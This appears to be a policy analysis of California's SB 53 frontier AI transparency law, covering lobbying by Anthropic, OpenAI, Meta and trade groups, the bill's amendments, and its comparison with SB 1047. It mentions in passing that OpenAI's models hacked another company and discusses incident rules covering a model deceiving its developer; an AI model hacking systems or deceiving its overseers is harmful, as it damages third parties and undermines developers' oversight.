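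The exemption is also hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company trying to block new competitors would not normally propose a revenue threshold that spares them, and legislators later raised that threshold to five times Anthropic's suggested figure. The trade associations opposing the bill complained that it was too lenient on risky small developers, which fits the law's terms better than Sacks's complaint does.

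Anthropic was not "principally responsible" for state regulation. States were already considering many AI bills, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when the bill had almost passed. Amodei pointed out that the Senate had rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that many politicians wanted to keep state laws regardless of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic did try to influence policy. Gizmodo reported that the company spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter, but found little evidence that the company had caused the state laws by itself.

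Axios wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation would not help it in Trump's Washington, where rivals such as OpenAI had better access. A company interested only in profit might have said nothing about SB 53 and avoided a public fight with the White House.

On this evidence, Anthropic probably saw a commercial benefit in SB 53, but the benefit was modest and depended on rivals becoming less careful. The same facts would fit a company that wanted the law only for safety reasons, because any law that makes careless developers more careful will cost them more than it costs developers who are already careful.

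### The charge returns in 2026

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks claimed that Anthropic wanted strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. This claim described SB 53 no more accurately than it had in 2025.

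Sacks also warned that a regulatory agency would become a "DMV for AI", where models would wait for tests and approval much as Americans queue for driving licences at state offices. SB 53 has no approval stage, so his warning is more relevant to a proposal Anthropic published later, which would let governments block dangerous models. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that this proposal too would cover only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

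Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies and favoured smaller ones. Kahn mostly sided with him, pointing out that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and a city can lose a few restaurants and still have competition. It works better for a law like SB 53, which lets a company publish its report and release its model on the same day, than for an approval system that could keep a new competitor from selling anything for months.

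## What did OpenAI, Meta, Google and the trade associations lobby for?

OpenAI asked California to excuse companies from its AI safety rules if they had signed the European Union's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The trade associations wanted a narrower bill or no bill, and legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably in the two weeks before it passed. Meta and Google argued against state AI laws in general, but neither is known to have published the changes it wanted in SB 53.

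### The official lists

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed formal positions on SB 53 on 11 September 2025, the day before the Assembly voted. The list of supporters has more than 50 names, including three versions of Encode's name. Anthropic is the only large AI developer on that list. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are not listed as supporters or opponents.

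Five groups opposed the bill outright: the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Insights Association registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made the changes they named. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

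CCIA's members included Google and Meta, and the Chamber of Progress also had AI developers as members. Lima-Strong reported that both associations urged Newsom to veto the bill. But a company can pay dues to an association for help with tax or privacy law and disagree with it about AI. The Consumer Technology Association represents more than 1,200 companies, so its letter is poor evidence of what any one of them thought.

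SB 53 had no registered opponents when the Senate passed it in May. At that point it contained only whistleblower rules and the plan for a public computing cluster. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis still listed no opponents, and recorded that the Chamber of Progress had offered to support an earlier version if it was amended. On 8 July Senator Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. By 16 July the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and CalChamber and a coalition of technology groups were demanding changes.

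### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the governor on 11 August. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he asked California, without naming SB 53, to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements once it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

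OpenAI was already close to qualifying on both counts. It had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it had agreed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing its models for abilities relevant to national security. Under Lehane's proposal, the company could have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

Lehane wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules. He also argued that federal and European bodies could run tests a state could not, especially tests that need sensitive information, and that Chinese companies would ignore state laws while their American competitors bore the cost. He warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which housing and infrastructure developers often blame for long delays. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and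 warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

SB 53 doesn't ask a state emergency office to test models for classified dangers, though he was right that such an office couldn't. The environmental comparison doesn't work well either, because SB 53 has no approval stage, while a builder may have to wait for a review before starting work. His best point was that a company that has written a safety framework for the EU should not have to write a different one for California, though SB 53 doesn't stop it from publishing the same document for both if it covers California's ten topics.

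The bigger problem is that Lehane's test was whether a company had signed an agreement. If a developer signed a federal agreement in January and skipped its promised safety tests in June, California would have no case because it would already have accepted the signature as compliance. The federal agency might have no case either if the agreement was voluntary.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubted that the company cared much about harmonised rules. Transformer quoted him as calling its position "very disingenuous", because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation. He suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". An OpenAI employee wrote in a private post that they were concerned about the company's messaging and about the fact that it worried Brundage.

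OpenAI signed the EU code, which Ball thought was much more demanding than SB 53. That is only weak evidence against Brundage's suspicion, because OpenAI had to comply with European law anyway to sell its products there, and signing the code was a convenient way to do so.

### What the legislature gave instead

The enacted law allows compliance through federal rules, but much more narrowly than Lehane proposed. The comparison below is based on his letter and the law's text.

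| | Lehane's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | The EU code or a similar framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that the Office of Emergency Services has designated |
| Duties it can replace | The state's requirements in general | Incident reporting only |
| How strict it must be | Not stated | At least substantially equivalent to California's reporting rules |
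| What the company does | Signs | Declares its choice to the state, then meets the federal standard |
| If the company falls short | Not stated | It violates SB 53 |

The last row could matter in practice. Suppose a federal agency issues guidance telling developers to report serious incidents within 10 days, and California designates it. A company that has chosen the federal route and reports on day 12 would violate SB 53, even though California's own rule allows 15 days. The company can revoke its choice, but the 10-day deadline applies until it does.

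Legislators probably wrote this clause after Lehane's letter, because it gives the power to the Office of Emergency Services, and incident reports went to the Attorney General until the amendments of 5 September. No public document shows that his letter prompted it. OpenAI had not endorsed the bill, but when Newsom signed it, the company said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). Eleven months later, after its models had hacked another company, OpenAI was asking the state for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

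### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

GovTech described Meta and OpenAI as among the "largest and most vocal opponents" of SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with the official lists. This may be because companies can lobby a senator's office without registering a position. Transformer had heard that industry was making most of its complaints to Wiener's office in private. After the signing, Meta publicly called the law "a positive step", according to Lima-Strong, and its spokesman Christopher Sgro said the company supported balanced AI regulation.

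Google's position on SB 53 is harder to establish. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) listed it with Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that had warned against state AI legislation. No public statement on SB 53 from Microsoft or xAI has surfaced. Anthropic told the legislature that Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had safety practices similar to its own, but that doesn't show that either company wanted a law requiring such practices.

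Lehane's proposal would have helped Meta less than most other frontier companies, which had signed the EU code. Meta had not signed it, so the company would have needed a federal agreement or some other framework to qualify.

The companies' lobbying spending shows how much they cared about AI policy, but not what they wanted from SB 53. Route Fifty (2026) reported that Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 on California lobbying related to "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence". Google had spent $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. Because of the journalism bill, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was related to AI.

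The associations' figures are even weaker evidence of lobbying on SB 53. Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* reported that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each spent about $200,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, and that CCIA spent $60,000. Tech Oversight's California branch supported the bill. Wiener did not add the disclosure rules until 8 July, so little or none of that money can have gone into fighting them.

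Much larger sums went into super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, reported that Meta had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them, one focused on California. Investors including Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had put an initial $100 million into a third, Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz also backed. Meta's California committee and Leading the Future both launched in late August, when legislators were about to vote on SB 53. However, none of these committees existed only to defeat the bill, and Brockman's donation is not evidence of OpenAI's position.

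### The joint letter from three associations

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet sent the legislature a joint letter after the 5 September amendments. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and listed their remaining objections. The committee's analysis quotes the letter at length.

The business groups first complained that the bill did not cover risky models made by small developers, a complaint supported by the working group's advice against size thresholds. They asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models", which is an unusual request from business groups because it would put more companies under the heavier rules. They also overstated the gap in coverage by writing as if frontier developers below the revenue threshold had no duties.

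The associations also shared two of Chilson's complaints. They wanted the bill to say that a developer isn't responsible for models that others have modified, and they thought existing whistleblower law was enough.

**Trade secrets.** The associations objected to having to justify the redactions that SB 53 allows. They preferred a rule that companies need not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information.

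The two rules would protect nearly the same information. Suppose a developer's framework includes a paragraph on the hardware that guards its model weights. Under SB 53, the developer can black out the paragraph, explain that the details would help a thief, and keep the original for five years. If even the explanation would reveal too much, it can say less. Under the associations' version, the developer could remove the paragraph without readers knowing that anything was missing, so a company could hide embarrassing information as easily as a real secret.

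The trade associations called it unnecessary for developers to send the state a summary of risks from internal use of their models every three months. The bill already allows "another reasonable schedule" if the developer specifies it in writing, so one that assesses these risks twice a year could propose to report twice a year.

They also worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. The law requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and exempts the summaries from public-records requests. It lets the state share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but that permission doesn't cover the summaries. These rules don't ensure that the office has good computer security, and it would hold summaries from all the leading developers. Companies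 can reduce the risk by leaving out technical details, since the law requires only a summary.

The associations cited the working group as warning against "this level of disclosure", but the passage they quoted does not really support them. It says that developers can publish general information about risks without undermining security, and should be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities. A confidential summary seems compatible with that advice.

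**Penalties.** The associations objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". However, $1 million is the maximum, and the amount must depend on the severity of the violation, so the fine for a missing contact address should be far smaller.

Still, the associations could have emphasised the text of the law more. It has no exemption for trivial mistakes, and its good-faith defence covers only false or misleading statements, not incomplete documents. The maximum penalty applies to each violation, and the law doesn't say how to count them. If a developer leaves the same summary out of its reports on four models, the Attorney General could argue that this is four violations and ask for up to $4 million.

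The trade associations thought 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident. SB 53 requires the initial report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The developer can amend the report after the deadline if it learns more.

Deciding when the 15 days begin may be harder. A model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer may need weeks to determine whether it does. The 15 days run from when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", but the law does not specify whether that means the first suspicious log entry or the end of the investigation.

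The associations also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise them. SB 53 gives no such grace period. It would have left companies with little reason to publish on time. Suppose a large developer releases a model on 1 March without the required summary of its risk assessments, and the Attorney General's office notices on 1 June. With a 60-day grace period, the company could publish the summary on 31 July, five months after releasing the model, and pay no penalty. A grace period limited to clerical errors would have been easier to defend, and the associations did say that enforcement should focus on material failures.

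### What changed before passage

Legislators weakened the bill in two batches of amendments. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the first on 29 August, and it appeared in print on 2 September. It removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold, and Transformer reported both changes before the second batch. The second batch followed on 5 September, according to LegiScan's record, and removed the protection for contractors.

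| Provision | Before the two batches | Enacted | Evidence about lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | The Consumer Technology Association attacked them on 12 August |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million | No public request for the higher figure is known |
| Highest penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million | The joint letter called even the lower figure excessive |
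| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | The joint letter opposed special whistleblower rules, but did not single out contractors |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised to the state in confidence | The joint letter raised security fears about the summaries |
| Power to redefine "large developer" | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Thierer and Frazier had complained about it in August |
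| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless made reasonably and in good faith | No specific request is known |

The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is the best evidence that lobbying mattered. The staff did not say which group had obtained which change.

The lobbying over SB 53's audits is fairly well documented. On 12 August, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him in their current form. It called the audits one of the problems with SB 1047 and said that adding them had moved the new bill in the wrong direction. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, had written on 7 August to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, in support of the version with audits. On 29 August, Wicks's committee approved an amended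 bill without them, as the opponents had wanted. The association was not necessarily responsible for the change, since other companies were complaining in private.

The association was less careful about the rest of the bill. It objected to measuring computing power by its cost, which Wiener had already replaced with a count of operations on 8 July. It was still listed as an opponent on 11 September, after its main objection to the text no longer applied, perhaps because it had not updated its position or because it thought AI rules should be federal anyway.

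The increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million is harder to explain. It did not help OpenAI, Google or Meta, whose revenues were far above both figures. It helped frontier developers with revenues between the two, which moved from the full set of duties to the basic ones. The three associations are very unlikely to have asked for the increase in their joint letter, since they argued there against thresholds based on size.

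The lower penalty helped the large developers. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fell from 2 percent of annual revenue to 0.2 percent. For the biggest companies, neither maximum would matter much compared with the embarrassment of being sued.

A few changes made the bill stricter. The 8 July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the enacted law lowered that to more than 50. The new two-tier system also gave basic duties to small frontier developers, which the $100 million threshold would have exempted. This addresses a small part of the associations' complaint about dangerous models from small companies.

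Trade groups still opposed the bill when Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and vice president of state affairs, had told Transformer that some of the opponents were "just never going to be happy".

### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

On 10 October, less than two weeks after the signing, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and Encode while the bill was pending. He said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with the papers as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. He had kept quiet until then to avoid distracting from SB 53.

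The subpoena was part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop the company from restructuring. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded documents about SB 53 and his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He said Musk had not funded Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

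Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that subpoenas were routine when an outside group joined a lawsuit. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. He said deputies often serve legal papers as a second job. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

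Questions about Musk's money were relevant to a lawsuit with Musk. It is harder to justify demanding documents about a state bill for that lawsuit, unless OpenAI had reason to think Musk was paying for the campaign, and Kwon did not offer one. That does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten Encode, since lawyers often ask for more than they need. But whatever OpenAI intended, a small non-profit that receives such a demand in the last weeks of a campaign has to spend time and money on it.

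Kwon's description of OpenAI's position matches the official lists, which don't include the company. But it describes Lehane's letter generously, because his proposal could have left SB 53 in force while excusing OpenAI from complying with it.

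## How do these positions compare with those on SB 1047, and what explains the shift?

Most of the companies, associations and analysts that fought SB 1047 in 2024 were milder about SB 53 a year later. Ball moved from opposition to qualified approval, and Anthropic from tentative support to an endorsement. OpenAI and Meta had openly opposed SB 1047 but made polite statements when Newsom signed SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz still objected. Positions probably changed mainly because SB 53 dropped the duty to keep models from causing harm, though that doesn't explain everyone's position.

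### Investors and start-ups in 2024

Andreessen Horowitz argued mainly that SB 1047 would burden start-ups, in a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August 2024. Wiener had said start-ups were safe because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that several companies it had funded had raised well over that amount to pay for training. It also objected to new liability, a required "kill switch" and criminal penalties for false safety certifications, and said the bill violated the dormant Commerce Clause.

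The firm made a valid point about well-funded start-ups, but it misapplied one of the bill's thresholds. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied to further training of a model the bill already covered, while the threshold for a model trained from scratch was 10^26.

Another of the firm's arguments would also count against SB 53. It predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk in their certifications, making the documents longer and less informative.

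Roughly 140 AI start-ups signed a letter that Y Combinator organised in June 2024. The letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), placed responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". It also warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traced the claim to a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Legislators removed the provision in August.

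Some investors and start-ups supported SB 1047. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures among the bill's supporters, along with Elicit and Depict.ai, two companies that later supported SB 53.

### OpenAI, Meta, Google and Musk

OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047 on 21 August 2024 in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) thought the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and federal agencies had the expertise. It was willing to leave issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California, but it did not complain about liability.

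Meta's main concern was open models. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of putting "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. People had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times, and Meta cannot see what they do with their copies, whereas OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT.

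The Markup reported that Google told legislators the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Microsoft also sent a long letter.

Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported SB 1047. On 26 August 2024 he called the bill "a tough call" but wrote that California "should probably pass" it because of AI's risk to the public (Fortune (2024)). He said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. Ball thought Musk's quarrel with OpenAI partly explained his support. Musk was posting for himself, and no separate statement from xAI is documented.

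### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. Ball later described "support if amended" as California's polite way of saying "oppose".

Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought the science was too new for officials to know what a good plan looked like. It wanted developers to design and publish their own plans, be honest about them, and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

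Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's proposed changes to SB 1047. On 21 August 2024, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added that "we are not certain of this". He was still worried about the audits and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

SB 53 contains much of what Anthropic requested in its July 2024 letter. Companies choose the contents of their plans, publish a redacted version and keep the original for five years. They have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. The whistleblower rules don't cover contractors, and cloud providers don't have to check their customers. These similarities make Anthropic's endorsement less surprising, though they don't show that Wiener's staff worked from its letter.

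SB 53 lacks the liability that Anthropic had wanted for bad plans. In August 2024, Anthropic called such incentives essential and warned that without them companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval (Anthropic 2024). The situation under SB 53 is close to that, since the law sets no minimum standard.

Anthropic endorsed the law anyway. It may have decided after the veto that a modest law was better than none, and Amodei said that SB 53 could have gone further. But Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, which gave it more to lose from liability than a year earlier, so its softer position also suited its interests.

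### The trade associations

In June 2024, 19 organisations were on record as opposing SB 1047 and two more as "oppose unless amended". They included associations of fuel retailers and land title companies, and the Flasher Barricade Association. Only nine groups were on the equivalent lists for SB 53.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA and the Insights Association all moved from outright opposition to SB 1047 to "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. BSA, a software trade group, seems to have moved the other way. It wanted amendments to SB 1047 in June 2024, and the 2025 list for SB 53 includes a "Business Software Association" among the outright opponents.

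Liability was central to the associations' case. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on 23 August, compared SB 1047 to a law requiring engine designers to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine. The comparison was unfair to the amended bill, which required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The associations' more serious question about reasonable care was whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead if it could not rule out that a stranger would retrain its model to help make a weapon.

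The chamber said no amount of clarification could fix SB 1047. In September a coalition told Newsom, in a letter published by CCIA (2024), that it would be "a mistake to presume that amendments have made any significant improvements". A year later CCIA, the chamber and TechNet thanked Wiener for improving SB 53.

### Ball, Thierer and Chilson

Ball attacked SB 1047 the week Wiener introduced it. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he wrote that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Under the first version, developers had to either rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model or accept heavy restrictions.

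To show why this was impractical, Ball had GPT-4 write an email telling the staff of a wastewater plant to reset their passwords. An IT manager might send the same message, as might a hacker who planned to add a malicious link. The model can't tell them apart, and its developer can't know how well every plant in the country guards against phishing.

Thierer and Chilson signed a June 2024 letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). Like Ball, they objected mainly that developers would have to guarantee in advance that nobody could misuse a general-purpose technology. In August, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill's basic fault was that it regulated how companies develop models.

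The June letter also pointed out an oddity in the $100 million cost test. If a company spent $101 million on training in January and computing prices then fell by 10 percent, a rival could train an equally large model in July for about $91 million. The bill would cover the first company but not the rival. SB 53 has no cost test, so both would be frontier developers.

Five days after the veto, Ball told Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, that he would have kept transparency about safety plans, which he called "just a good idea in general for the industry". He said the dispute over SB 1047 had largely been about how capable AI would become, and that the leading companies knew far more about that than he did. He wanted them to share more of what they knew before anyone wrote pre-emptive rules.

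Ball also thought legislators might be able to rescue the whistleblower protections, and perhaps audits of safety plans, though he preferred federal legislation. He said he was working on a transparency proposal with a friend. This was probably the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, by an AI policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher, which appeared on 16 October 2024. By August 2025 Ball had become more sceptical of audits.

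Ball had therefore accepted the central idea of SB 53 three months before Wiener introduced the bill and nine months before Wiener added the disclosure rules. His verdict changed mostly because he was judging a different bill.

### Both bills compared

"Not documented" in the table means that no public position on that bill is known. It doesn't mean the person or company was neutral.

| Actor | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
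|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised it, but praised some provisions for start-ups |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | Not documented |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position; sought a way to comply through other frameworks, then welcomed the signing |
| Meta | Opposed | No registered position; called it "a positive step" after the signing |
| Google | Opposed | Not documented, though it warned against state AI laws in general |
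| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Not documented |
| xAI | Not documented | Not documented |
| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | Opposed |
| Dean Ball | Opposed | Qualified approval |
| Adam Thierer | Opposed | Critical in passing; wanted Congress to act |
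| Neil Chilson | Opposed | Opposed, but found it less onerous |

### The safety duties and liability were gone

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The narrower scope would explain why Ball and the trade associations that softened their positions did so, since they had objected most to duties that SB 53 leaves out. It would also explain Meta's shift, since SB 53 sets no technical standard for Meta to meet and doesn't hold it responsible for what others do with Llama.

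For Anthropic it is half right. The company disliked enforcement before any harm, but it had wanted to keep some liability after a disaster.

SB 53's lighter requirements don't explain OpenAI's shift well if its 2024 letter gave its real reasons for opposing SB 1047. OpenAI objected in the letter to states regulating national security, and SB 53 does regulate it, since it covers biological weapons and loss of control, even though it only requires disclosure. Either OpenAI cared less about that principle when the bill was easy to obey, or it had other reasons in 2024 that it didn't give. Thierer kept to the same principle and remained critical. Musk didn't need persuading because he had supported the stricter SB 1047.

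Some of SB 1047's supporters would say that SB 53 dropped less of SB 1047 than it seems. In *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz agreed with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that the August 2024 amendments had made SB 1047 mainly a transparency bill. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, noted in the same episode that existing law already required companies to take reasonable care.

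But SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care, and Ball thought nobody knew what that meant for a frontier model. A company can check whether it has published a document more easily than whether a court will call its precautions reasonable, so the change was probably larger for the companies than Labenz implies.

### Start-ups were largely exempt

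Wiener had argued that SB 1047 would spare most small start-ups as well, because of its thresholds of $100 million for training a model and $10 million for modifying one (Ghaffary (2024)). Opponents answered that start-ups build on other companies' models, so even a start-up with no legal duties would suffer if Meta stopped releasing open models for fear of lawsuits. SB 53 mostly removes that worry by dropping the liability, so the exemption for start-ups explains little of the shift.

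The revenue threshold helps a start-up that spends heavily before it earns anything. Suppose one with no revenue spends $120 million on computing to train a frontier model. Under SB 1047 it would have needed a safety protocol and yearly audits, and a first violation that caused harm could have cost it $12 million in penalties. Under SB 53 it has only the basic duties and faces no civil penalty.

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 1047 would burden start-ups. SB 53 should have largely resolved that objection, but the firm also didn't want states to regulate how companies develop AI. For that reason, the firm's Collin McCune criticised SB 53 even though he acknowledged its help for start-ups.

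Y Combinator may have stayed quiet because of the exemption, but no statement confirms this. The exemption can't explain the positions of OpenAI, Meta or Google, which were far too big to benefit from it. It was one of the things Ball liked about SB 53, but Chilson and the trade associations considered it a fault.

### Large developers already published such documents

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic, one of the 16, cited the promise in its July letter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted such frameworks by then. Senator Scott Wiener's office later said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

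The companies' Seoul promises can't by themselves explain why anyone softened in 2025, because they came before OpenAI, Meta and Google sent their letters against SB 1047. The promises do help explain why a bill that only required companies to publish and follow a plan met less resistance than one that also allowed the plan itself to be judged.

The EU code is a more plausible explanation, because companies were signing up to it in the summer of 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53. OpenAI (2025) told Newsom that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". A developer that has written a safety framework for European regulators can adapt it for California with little extra work. This explanation fits OpenAI, even though it asked California to accept the code instead of requiring a separate framework. The code made less difference to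 Anthropic, because it was already publishing its safety policy.

The EU code doesn't explain Meta's position, since Meta refused to sign it and still called SB 53 a positive step. Existing practices don't explain xAI's silence either. Lawfare said SB 53 compelled disclosure from companies that had not followed best practices, and gave xAI's opaque safety testing as an example. By that account, xAI had more to change than its rivals, but it is not known to have objected. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator train no frontier models, so existing practices explain little about their positions.

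### The governor's working group had recommended disclosure

Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then helped lead the group whose report recommended disclosure. Her role made it harder to dismiss disclosure as a project of the people who had written the earlier bill. Kevin Frazier had described SB 1047 as a "litmus test" in which supporters counted as part of the AI safety community and critics were shut out. SB 53, by contrast, came with advice from academics Newsom had picked himself.

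This probably mattered most to Newsom, who could sign SB 53 without abandoning his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. It may also have persuaded some companies that he was likely to sign, which would have made an all-out campaign against the bill seem less worthwhile, but this is a guess.

The group's report does less to explain why some changed sides. Ball and Anthropic both favoured published safety plans before the group had produced anything. The trade associations used the report against SB 53, and it didn't win over Andreessen Horowitz or Chilson.

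### Opponents complained in private

If industry took most of its complaints about SB 53 to Wiener's office, as Transformer reported, its opposition had softened less since SB 1047 than it appeared to. OpenAI is the clearest example, since its public letter to Newsom didn't name the bill. Meta may be another, since GovTech described it as a vocal opponent.

Private lobbying was not new in 2025, however. OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, according to Ghaffary, and OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions in the same letter that announced its opposition. The companies also campaigned publicly against SB 1047 in 2024, but most of them kept to private lobbying on SB 53 in 2025, which suggests they thought the newer bill was less worth fighting.

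This explanation doesn't fit Andreessen Horowitz, the Consumer Technology Association or Chilson, who all criticised SB 53 openly. It doesn't fit Ball or Anthropic either, because neither was hiding any opposition.

Opponents also had less time. Wiener published the text of SB 1047 in early February 2024, and the argument over it grew from May until the final votes at the end of August. He added the disclosure rules to SB 53 on 8 July 2025, and the legislature passed the bill 67 days later. Even a company that disliked SB 53 as much as SB 1047 would have had little time to organise another letter from 140 start-ups.

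## Did SB 53 become a national model or a target for federal override?

SB 53 became both. New York amended its own frontier AI law in March 2026 to match California's, and Illinois passed a similar law in July that adds independent audits. Over the same period, Republicans in Washington repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. The main House bill on frontier AI then borrowed much of SB 53's wording while barring states from regulating the same subjects.

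These events test the patchwork argument, which nearly every critic of SB 53 made and even Anthropic accepted when it said federal rules would be better. A company that operates nationally must track and obey every state's AI laws, so the more those laws differ, the more it spends for the same amount of safety. If all 50 states passed identical disclosure laws, a developer would mostly have to send one document to 50 offices. But if each state required a different test or defined an incident differently, compliance could take up much of the safety team's time.

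### New York moved towards California

When Newsom signed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act had passed the legislature and was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from October 2025, explained how the New York bill went further than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, whatever their revenue. They had to describe reasonable protections in their safety plans and could not release a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A repeat violation could have cost them $30 million. New York was therefore close to reviving the parts of SB 1047 that the industry had most disliked.

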